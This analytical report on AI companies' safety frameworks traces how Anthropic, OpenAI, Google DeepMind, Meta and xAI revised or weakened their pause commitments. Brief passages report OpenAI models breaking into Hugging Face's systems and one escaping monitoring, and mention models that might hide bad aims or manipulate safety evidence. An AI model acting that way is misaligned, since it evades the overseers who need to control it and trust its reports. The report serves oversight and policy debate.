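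The clause could reduce this pressure by making it less bad to lose. Felstead cites a model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman in which enmity between competing teams can increase the danger of a disaster. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose OpenAI has a 40% chance of winning if it is careful and a 60% chance if it cuts corners. A careful winner, whichever company it is, has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a winner that cuts corners has a 20% chance. The rival is always careful. Count OpenAI's own safe success as 1, a catastrophe as 0, and the rival's safe success as *v*:

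value of being careful = (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.6 × 0.9 × *v*) = 0.36 + 0.54*v*

value of cutting corners = (0.6 × 0.8) + (0.4 × 0.9 × *v*) = 0.48 + 0.36*v*

Being careful is better if *v* is more than two-thirds. The charter's account of the mission implies that *v* is 1, since OpenAI would count a rival's safe and beneficial AGI as a success. For an investor who owns shares only in OpenAI and cares only about their value, *v* is close to 0. An assistance agreement could bring *v* closer to 1 for OpenAI's investors by giving them a share of the rival's profits.

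The main difficulty is that a company with a low *v* has the strongest reason to deny that the condition is met. It can claim that its rival is careless or that AGI is still far off, and outsiders will rarely have the evidence to prove otherwise. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of the race and finds that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. The stop-and-assist clause is a different kind of pledge, but it also relies on a company to give up an advantage when nobody can force it to.

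The same model suggests a limit to what OpenAI could achieve by sharing its safety methods. When safety research becomes more productive, the labs in the model race faster because the risk is lower, and this cancels 26–34% of the improvement.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first. The clause would not apply to such a leader, so OpenAI would go on competing in the sort of race it had hoped to avoid. Even if the leader were careful, other companies could keep pressuring it after OpenAI had stopped, because the promise binds only OpenAI.

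Finally, the clause could leave one project with too much power. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay with the company, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". This is a serious objection to helping the leader win, although OpenAI benefits from making it. OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power". An assistance agreement could give governments or other companies a say in how the winner uses AGI, but the clause does not require it to.

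## What became of Anthropic's commitment to pause?

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay new models whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's statement for the British government, describes this as perhaps the most notable part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It was also Anthropic's best-known promise. In February 2026, the company publicly replaced this commitment with a much narrower one that depends on what its competitors do. OpenAI, by contrast, left its promise about rivals on its website but stopped mentioning it.

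### The rule of 2023

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels. Level 1 was for models, such as a chess program, that clearly could not cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe meant thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, directly caused by a model. Level 2 covered the models of the day, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to help much more than a search engine would. A model reached level 3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks related to copying itself and surviving without human help. Anthropic did not define level 4, but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

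Each level required containment measures before Anthropic trained a model at that level, since someone could steal a model even before its release. At level 3, this meant security that would probably keep out criminals and make theft expensive even for a state. Each level also required deployment measures before anyone used the model, including Anthropic's own staff. At level 3, world-class experts would spend dozens of hours per topic trying to get seriously dangerous help from the model despite its safeguards, and Anthropic would deploy it only if they failed.

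Anthropic planned to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected danger. In the worst case, a model would pass the warning point just after one test and grow fourfold before the next, when it would still be a further 1.5-fold increase away from the expected danger level.

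If a model set off a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic had to pause training and investigate. It could resume if it found that the test had been too cautious, wrote a better one and amended the policy. Otherwise it had to define the next safety level and put that level's containment measures in place. If a model had already passed the danger threshold, the company would lock down the weights, and executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

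Anthropic's commitment was a far more complete tripwire than OpenAI's clause because it had a trigger, a safety margin, a testing schedule, a required action and a condition for ending the pause. But Anthropic judged its own models, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to guard the company's public mission.

Two passages later became important. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own, because that could start a race to the bottom. It also described one situation that might justify "a substantial loosening of these restrictions", in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then consult governments and, as far as possible, make its case in public.

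### How the rule changed

| Version | Trigger | Required action | Power to amend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Tests set below each danger level | Pause training until safeguards are ready | Board, after consulting the Trust |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic cannot show that a model is well below a threshold | Upgrade safeguards, and reduce the risk in the meantime if they are late | Anthropic may change tests without the board's prior approval |
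| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds for AI research instead of one, and a new one for state weapons programmes | Separate requirements for each research threshold | Anthropic drops its promise to define each level ahead of time |
| 2.2, May 2025 | No change | Level 3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders | No change |
| 3.0, February 2026 | For any duty to delay, AI that could double the pace of progress | Delay only in two situations that involve competitors | Board, after consulting the Trust, but roadmap goals can change separately |
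| 3.1 to 3.3, April and May 2026 | Revised thresholds for AI research and novel weapons | Anthropic adds that it remains free to pause | The Trust gains powers over outside review |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or a doubled pace of progress | No change | No change |

The early changes did not all weaken the policy. Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) committed the company to treating a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. It also added a threshold for AI research, which a model would reach by doing the work of an entry-level researcher or by dramatically accelerating progress.

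But the same version softened the response. Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed level 3 safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, however, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". In 2023 the company had promised to pause training before studying the risk, but now it could decide that a temporary measure was enough.

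Anthropic also turned the old threshold for self-copying into a checkpoint that triggered more testing, because it had concluded that the abilities it first considered did not require level 3 safeguards. It stopped writing particular tests into the policy because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. Leaving them out was practical, but it let the company change how it measured a threshold without amending the policy.

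In version 2.1, Anthropic split the research threshold in two. Once AI could do an entry-level researcher's job, the company would need level 3 security and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing bad aims. If AI dramatically accelerated progress, the company would need at least level 4 security, strong enough to stop states from stealing the weights. Anthropic had not worked out the rest of level 4. Less than two months before it first activated level 3, it dropped its promise to define each level in advance, arguing that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups.

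The change in version 2.2 was smaller but came even closer to the deadline, in the same month that Anthropic activated level 3. It removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people level 3 security had to stop. Anthropic argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may well be right, but a company is under less pressure to build a required safeguard if it can change the requirement in the month it takes effect.

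### What version 3.0 put in its place

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a rewrite released in February 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A table lists the company's plans and its more ambitious recommendations for the industry for each of four dangers: familiar chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research.

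The gap is small for familiar weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations, but much larger for automated research. For that, Anthropic thinks every leading developer should make a strong argument that even the most capable states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. It also thinks developers should show that no insider, including the chief executive, could do so. Because AI may by then be writing much of the safety analysis, Anthropic adds that developers should consider whether the AI has manipulated the evidence.

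Anthropic itself promises to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, check its models' behaviour systematically, and improve its internal attacks on its own safeguards. These measures are useful, but the company could carry out all of them and still be unable to make the argument it recommends. It says of the industry-wide standards, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

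In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets goals and dates for its own plans. It calls these "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and will openly grade its progress on them. It may change the goals, though it will try not to lower one merely because it fell short.

The early results are good. By April, Anthropic had started its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on data retention. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it also met a harder goal in October, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system for finding ways around its weapons safeguards, and it compared the system with the combined efforts of the outsiders in its bug bounty programmes. But Anthropic picks goals it thinks it can achieve. Meeting them shows that deadlines help it get work done, but is weak evidence of what it would do if safety required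 it to stop.

The other main addition is the risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers all public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks, including any that do large-scale research on their own. A rule that applied only to releases would miss those internal models. In each report, the company must explain why it thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks.

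The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a report's assessment is adequate. If Anthropic justifies continuing largely by pointing to the risks other companies create anyway, a kind of comparison it had ruled out in its 2023 footnote, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The company must also describe what it knows about its competitors and what it has done to warn the public.

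Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. The reviewers may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see almost everything. Anthropic asks them to publish their views within 30 days, including any criticism of what it withheld, but they cannot stop a model. In April the company gave the Trust the right to request reviews and to approve the choice of reviewers, which makes it harder for the company to pick friendly ones.

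### What duty to pause remains?

The remaining duties are in an appendix on competitors. The table below follows version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026). The table assumes that Anthropic has built a highly capable model or is about to.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it must do |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that none of them will soon have such a model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
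| Strong evidence that all those with such a model, or close to one, can show that risk is contained | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| At least one close competitor cannot show this | No duty to delay |
| Too little evidence to tell | No stated duty to delay, so Anthropic uses its judgement |

The appendix also requires Anthropic to make a significant effort to catch up if a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a cost Anthropic could match, but it doesn't require Anthropic to delay anything.

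So Anthropic has no duty to delay if even one close competitor is careless, which is the situation that people who fear a race worry about most. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to show that its models are safe. The chance that all three could do so is only 51% (0.8³). Even then, Anthropic would need strong evidence that they could, and AI companies keep much of that evidence secret.

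The rewrite also changed what happens when Anthropic is unsure. Under version 2.0, Anthropic would apply the stricter safeguards if it had doubts about a model, whereas the appendix leaves it free to continue if it has doubts about competitors. Because "highly capable" refers only to automated research, a model that could help design a new biological weapon does not trigger a duty to delay. Anthropic still promises to apply at least its level 3 protections to such a model.

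In version 3.1, from April, the company clarified that it might pause in other cases too, and in the July version it says it would "strongly consider" doing so. The addition creates no obligation, since the company was always free to pause.

The appendix became relevant in November, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research. It is unclear whether the appendix's duties apply, because Anthropic based the declaration on its future models and overall pace, and judged that its newest released model still fell short. The appendix does cover a model that the company "will imminently develop". But the leading companies were only a few months apart, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence of a lasting lead, and it had not announced that all its competitors were safe. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.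 He found nothing on the policy page later than the August risk report, so version 3.4 was apparently still in force on 12 November.

Anthropic has since taken two steps to slow down, though the appendix did not obviously require either. It adopted the 14-day waiting period, and on 30 November it announced that it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to improve security (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

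### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic credits the old policy with some successes. It made the company build better filters against weapons misuse, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. But Anthropic also says that thresholds proved ambiguous, that governments moved slowly on AI safety, and that a company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. For the last claim it cites RAND, an American research organisation, which called its highest standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible". Meeting that standard would mean withstanding the most capable state hackers, and RAND thinks companies would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

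Anthropic could have kept the promise in name by defining levels 4 and 5 so loosely that it would be sure to comply. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. I think it deserves some credit for that, because a company that quietly weakened its safeguards would have been much harder to criticise.

However, these reasons support different changes. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason for better tests or a wider safety margin. If a safeguard is impossible, the company can look for another that works as well, or stop, as the 2023 rule required. Slow governments matter because Anthropic had hoped they would help by the time it reached the higher levels. But Amodei writes that many policymakers became more open to action after Mythos Preview appeared in April, and Anthropic did not restore the general duty to pause in its later revisions.

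The case for removing the pause depends mostly on what competitors would do. Anthropic argues that if it stopped alone, the least careful companies would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. It says this could make the world more dangerous overall.

If Anthropic and two rivals each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be 27%. If Anthropic stopped and nothing else changed, it would fall to 19%. A pause would increase the combined risk only if it raised each rival's risk from 10% to more than 14.6%. If Anthropic's own risk were only 5% and each rival's were still 10%, the combined risk would start at 23%, and the threshold for each rival would be about 12.3%.

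The argument is therefore stronger the safer Anthropic is compared with its rivals. But the old rule required Anthropic to pause only when its own safeguards were inadequate for its model, which is when its safety advantage would be most in doubt. The argument could still be right, for instance if Anthropic's research greatly improves its rivals' safety, but the company has not shown that the effect is that large.

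Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, had argued in his 2024 primer for starting with rough rules and improving them. He had also described an escape clause for a company with a careless rival. These arguments are a good defence of most of the revisions since 2023. They fit the removal of the pause less well, because a company with such an escape clause keeps its promise until the careless rival appears, and Anthropic wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anthropic could have kept the duty to pause and added an exception, but it instead removed the duty in all but two cases.

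### Did the promise ever constrain anything?

Some of Anthropic's staff had compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Critics reply that a promise is not a constraint if the company drops it when keeping it becomes difficult. Anthropic itself had encouraged people to see the policy as binding when it told readers in 2023 to expect "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two.

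The policy led Anthropic to build the level 3 safeguards and apply them even though it could not tell whether its models had crossed the threshold, so the critics' claim is too strong. Anthropic describes the money and effort this took as reasonable. The policy therefore constrained the company while compliance was manageable, and Anthropic rewrote it when it expected that to change.

The timing also lends the critics some support. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had written that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do an entry-level researcher's job. Crossing that threshold would not have forced a pause, since it required only level 3 security and a written safety case. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a stricter requirement, at least level 4 security, for models that could dramatically accelerate research.

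The promise had not yet required Anthropic to pause when the company rewrote its policy. Nine months later, Anthropic declared that it expected such an acceleration. If version 2.2 had still been in force, Anthropic would probably have needed security strong enough to stop state attackers, and it might have had to stop training more capable models until that security was in place. This is uncertain because the old and new thresholds differ and the declaration was not about a particular model.

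Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Breaking them did harm whether or not a pause was imminent. Someone who took a job at Anthropic in 2024, or argued that voluntary commitments made a strict law unnecessary, may have done so partly because the company had promised to stop if it could not continue safely. By the time the company changed the policy in 2026, that person had already acted on the promise.

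### Gains and losses

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment as a pause in development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Outsiders could in principle compare the protections with the level reached and say that the company should have stopped. Under version 3.0, they can usually say only that the company's argument for continuing is poor.

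Outsiders do have more to read now, because risk reports cover the company's whole situation, while the old reports dealt mainly with whether a model had crossed a threshold. The reviews have already been useful. METR's reviewers publicly disagreed with how Anthropic had presented its research speed-up, which they could do only because they had seen the private version of the August report.

GovAI also notes that company frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. These laws increased the policy's influence, but Anthropic describes them as requiring companies to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It does not claim that they require a company to pause when its safeguards fall behind, so these transparency rules did not replace Anthropic's own promise to pause.

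Whether replacing the old promise was worthwhile depends on whether Anthropic would have kept it. If Anthropic would have paused, the change removed a real limit on one of the leading companies in return for some documentation. The new version is better if the company would have found a way around the rule, because it now at least admits what it will not do. The earlier revisions suggest that Anthropic would have kept looking for ways to comply without pausing, but they don't show that it wouldn't have paused in the end.

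### Breach, amendment or correction?

The written policy appears to have permitted the change. Anthropic had reserved the right since 2023 to update any part of the policy, and the pause had no special protection. If the board approved version 3.0 after consulting the Trust, Anthropic followed its own procedure.

I think Anthropic still broke the promise people reasonably understood it to have made. In 2023 it told readers to expect mostly incremental updates, and the one large loosening it described was for an extreme emergency. In 2026 it loosened the central commitment without claiming such an emergency. It also gave up the principle in its footnote, which it had adopted precisely because competition would tempt companies to lower their standards. When Anthropic made the promise, it already knew of the danger that competitors would not stop.

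Parts of the rewrite corrected mistakes, such as prescribing detailed safeguards for models that did not exist yet, but the change to the pause commitment did not. Experience showed that a pause would be expensive and that governments were slower to help than Anthropic had hoped, but it did not show that continuing without adequate safeguards was safe.

The answer affects how much weight to give other voluntary promises. If the change was an ordinary amendment, then any safety framework that a company's board can rewrite should be treated as a statement of current plans, not as a substitute for law. If it was a breach, Anthropic's own promises to lengthen its waiting period or hold back a dangerous model deserve less trust. If it was a correction, other companies should not promise to pause alone, and only governments or an agreement between companies could require a pause.

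How quickly a company can amend its rules also matters. In 2023 Anthropic promised to publish changes before they took effect. Since version 3.0 it has allowed itself to publish them the day they take effect, and it released version 3.0 that way. Staff, customers and officials who had relied on the commitment to pause had no public notice period in which to object.

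## How well have other companies kept their safety commitments?

Other leading companies have loosened their commitments too, though less openly than Anthropic. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concluded that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI. The companies' documents partly support the reviewers' conclusion, but they also added new dangers to test for and some stricter safeguards in the same revisions.

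### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, covered cyberattacks, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The version that replaced it in April 2025, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks only dangers that meet five criteria. A danger must be plausible, measurable, new and severe, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Severe means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

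OpenAI now tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of research topics because it could not fully study them outside classified settings. It did the same with a model's ability to act alone for long periods or to copy itself, because it did not yet understand those dangers well enough. OpenAI still studies these topics but sets no High or Critical threshold for them.

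OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework entirely, arguing that it did not meet the criteria and that much of the problem needed a response from society as a whole. The essay *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* replies that no such response could cope with persuasion at the Critical level OpenAI had described in 2023. OpenAI (2026) returned to the subject in May 2026 by including harmful manipulation in a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet new legal requirements in California and the EU.

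The change most relevant to a fast takeoff made OpenAI's framework stronger. In 2025, OpenAI gave AI self-improvement its own category, having previously treated it as part of autonomy. A model reaches the High threshold if, compared with 2024, it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it speeds up progress to five times the 2024 pace for several months. At Critical, OpenAI must halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

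OpenAI's speed test would give a late warning, because the faster pace must last "several months" before the test is met. OpenAI's example of a single step is the advance from its model o1 to o3, which would take four weeks at that pace. If "several months" means four, OpenAI could take about four of these steps, or 20 months of progress at the 2024 rate, before it met the test. Anthropic's threshold is lower, at only a doubling of the pace of progress. OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning than its speed test.

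OpenAI also replaced its rule that a model could be released only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower. It removed the low and medium levels, saying they had played no part in its work, and may now release a model rated High once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The change is smaller than it looks, because both rules allow the release of a dangerous model with good enough safeguards. But the old rule set the level to which the risk had to fall. Now an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI's leaders can reject its advice.

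The AI Lab Watch project tracks companies' safety work. Its blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the second version of the framework "clearly better but underspecified". The post praises the attention to internally deployed models with bad aims, but criticizes OpenAI for rarely saying how sure it must be that a safeguard works, which makes the document a weak commitment.

### The clause about careless rivals

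The most disputed addition lets OpenAI lower its requirements if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must then judge that lowering the requirements "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", and "publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment". It must also keep its own safeguards "more protective" than the competitor's and give evidence that they are.

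In its announcement, OpenAI mentioned only a rival's release of such a system. The framework also covers systems that a rival has developed but not released, although OpenAI would find those much harder to confirm.

These conditions are stricter than a general right to match competitors, but they become easier to meet as the rival becomes more reckless, because weaker safeguards at OpenAI add less to the overall risk once a terrorist can get help from someone else's model. The final condition also ties the minimum to the least careful developer's safeguards. If OpenAI and another company with the same clause both scored 8 out of 10 for their safeguards, and a third company released an equally capable model that scored 2, the first two could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the third.

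Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) were split on the revision, and critics objected to the clause, among other things. OpenAI has not announced any adjustment under the clause. Its conditions require an announcement, so the company has either never used it or broken its own rules by using it in secret. There is no evidence of secret use, and the changes OpenAI announced in August 2026 made its safeguards stricter.

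### The framework in 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it did not do so. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated a model Critical for the first time, for its skill at cyberattacks, and still referred readers to the April 2025 framework. Two weeks earlier, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had said that OpenAI needed an approach that went beyond the framework. In late September, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

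After one of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert. But outsiders cannot rely on a practice as they could on a published duty if the company has not yet put it into its rules.

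There was also a dispute about who would apply the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

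### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made its most precise promise in July 2023, when it pledged to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligence over four years. It set up a team called Superalignment to lead the work. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

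OpenAI's promise was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fifth of the computing power the company had in 2023, not a fifth of whatever it had later. If capacity tripled every year, that fixed amount would be 6.7% of the total after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three.

OpenAI could argue that the four years end only in July 2027, and that alignment research by other teams counts, since it said in 2024 that it would spread the team's work across the company. Outsiders cannot check this without knowing how much computing power went to alignment. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses about a fifth, but that is a fifth of the computing power used to run the models it monitors, and it goes to monitoring rather than alignment research.

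### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026, mostly by adding to it. The first version covered autonomy, biology, cyberattacks and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024). The second added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides bad aims (Google DeepMind, 2025). Later revisions added manipulation and the company's internal use of its own models.

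In April 2026, Google DeepMind added a second kind of threshold and a stricter level of security to its Frontier Safety Framework. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of that update, calls it an improvement but finds the new section on governance thin. The company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

Google DeepMind's framework had never strictly required a pause, and its commitment to stop weakened over the same period. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some safeguards do society little good unless everyone applies them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the company had since effectively voided its earlier pause commitments.

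Meta published its first framework in February 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) reports that a revised version followed on 14 July that year. In April 2026 Meta replaced that version with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which adds loss of control to the earlier risks from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new framework "more rigorous". The institute's reviewers praised its analysis of threats but objected that it did not disclose thresholds and gave the board no power over deployment. They also concluded that Meta had backslid on its pause commitments.

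xAI published a draft in February 2025 and planned to update it within three months. xAI (2025) published the next version only in August, and described thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". In December xAI (2025) replaced that version with one written to comply with California's new law, and in June 2026 xAI (2026) published another that followed the EU's code of practice. The institute's reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because no procedure linked crossing one to a decision about deployment. They had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, so their verdict does not cover the latest version.

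### What do the scoring studies measure?

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, on matters such as testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would also score zero, so the study may understate how well companies kept that commitment.

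Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria that they adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risks. Scores ranged from about 8% to 35%, and Anthropic's framework had the highest. SaferAI's earlier ratings used a scale from 0%, for a principle the company had not mentioned, to 100%, for one it applied in an exemplary way (Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025)).

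The two sets of percentages are not comparable, because a company could keep every promise in a vague framework and still score badly with SaferAI, or break a promise in a detailed one and score well.

The AI Safety Index covers practice as well as policy. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

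| Company | Overall score (maximum 4.3) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic came first even though the reviewers thought that its retreat from pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". It could still come first because the index also covers many other things, such as transparency and research, and each reviewer chose how much weight to give each indicator. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The institute organised that statement, so the score partly reflects agreement with the institute's own position. The ranking is useful for comparing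 companies' openness and general effort, but it cannot show which company would stop when its rules required it to.

### The promises made in Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 provide a simpler test, because all sixteen companies promised to publish a framework by February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR's comparison of published frameworks, lists twelve companies. Two of them, Magic and NVIDIA, joined the commitments after the summit, so ten of the original sixteen eventually published one. Mistral and Z.ai, which had signed, still had no framework when the institute reviewed them in 2026.

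The companies had also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below their own threshold. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, six of which came from original signatories. The institute's reviewers concluded that four of those six, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had since weakened or dropped their promises to pause. They did not review the other two, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42.

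The count is a little harsh, because a company could satisfy part of the Seoul promise by refusing to deploy a dangerous model, even if it kept developing it. But it could still use the model internally to automate AI research, the use that matters most in a fast takeoff.

### What the cases have in common

| Commitment | Date | Later change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a fifth of its 2023 computing power for alignment | July 2023 | OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, reportedly without having supplied the full share | OpenAI would spread the work across its research teams |
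| OpenAI: test for dangerous persuasion | December 2023 | OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025 | It does not meet the criteria and needs society-wide solutions |
| OpenAI: release only at medium risk or lower | December 2023 | Since April 2025, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | The low and medium levels played no part in practice |
| OpenAI: safeguards with no exception for rivals' conduct | December 2023 | Since April 2025, OpenAI may lower them if a rival is careless | A rival's system limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can reduce risk |
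| Google DeepMind: pause or add protocols if safeguards are late | May 2024 | Since February 2025, adoption may depend on other developers | Some safeguards do little good unless everyone applies them |
| Sixteen companies: publish a framework by February 2025 | May 2024 | Six had not appeared in METR's comparison | No common reason |
| Meta: conditions for halting development | February 2025 | Meta had weakened them by June 2026, according to the institute's reviewers | Meta calls its new framework more rigorous |
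| xAI: update its draft within three months | February 2025 | xAI took about six months | None given publicly |
| OpenAI: expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical | April 2025 | OpenAI rated Astra Critical under the old framework in September 2026 | OpenAI was still developing a new approach |

Companies most often weaken a safeguard or a pause because of what competitors might do. The institute's reviewers found the same reasoning among "all the developers" and warned that it encourages a race to the bottom. OpenAI's version at least has conditions that outsiders could use to criticise it.

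Companies also tend to revise their rules shortly before those rules would start to constrain them. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it said it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm. Anthropic removed its general duty to pause soon after it found that it could hardly rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for AI research. The timing could be innocent, since a company learns most about a rule when it prepares to apply it. Some of the technical changes were sensible, such as OpenAI's separate category for self-improvement. But if companies were only correcting mistakes, some should also have made their duty to pause stricter, and the institute's reviewers found that companies had only weakened it.

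Laws and accidents produced most of the recent improvements. xAI rewrote its framework to comply with California's law. OpenAI added a document on its legal duties and expanded its monitoring after the Hugging Face breach. These changes give outsiders more information about what companies do, or make an accident less likely, but they do not replace a promise to stop.

Even a precise promise can be impossible for outsiders to check. OpenAI's pledge to give alignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 was the easiest of all to express as a number, but only OpenAI knows how much it had secured and how much it has since given.

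## What happened when a model crossed a threshold?

Companies revised most of their pause commitments before any model had reached the level that would trigger them. The best-documented exception is OpenAI's rule about cyberattacks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold. It held back some of Astra's training and released the model four weeks later. But in July OpenAI had learned that some of its other models had broken into another company's systems, and much of the slowdown was a response to that.

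### The Critical threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them. A model is also rated Critical if it can devise a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

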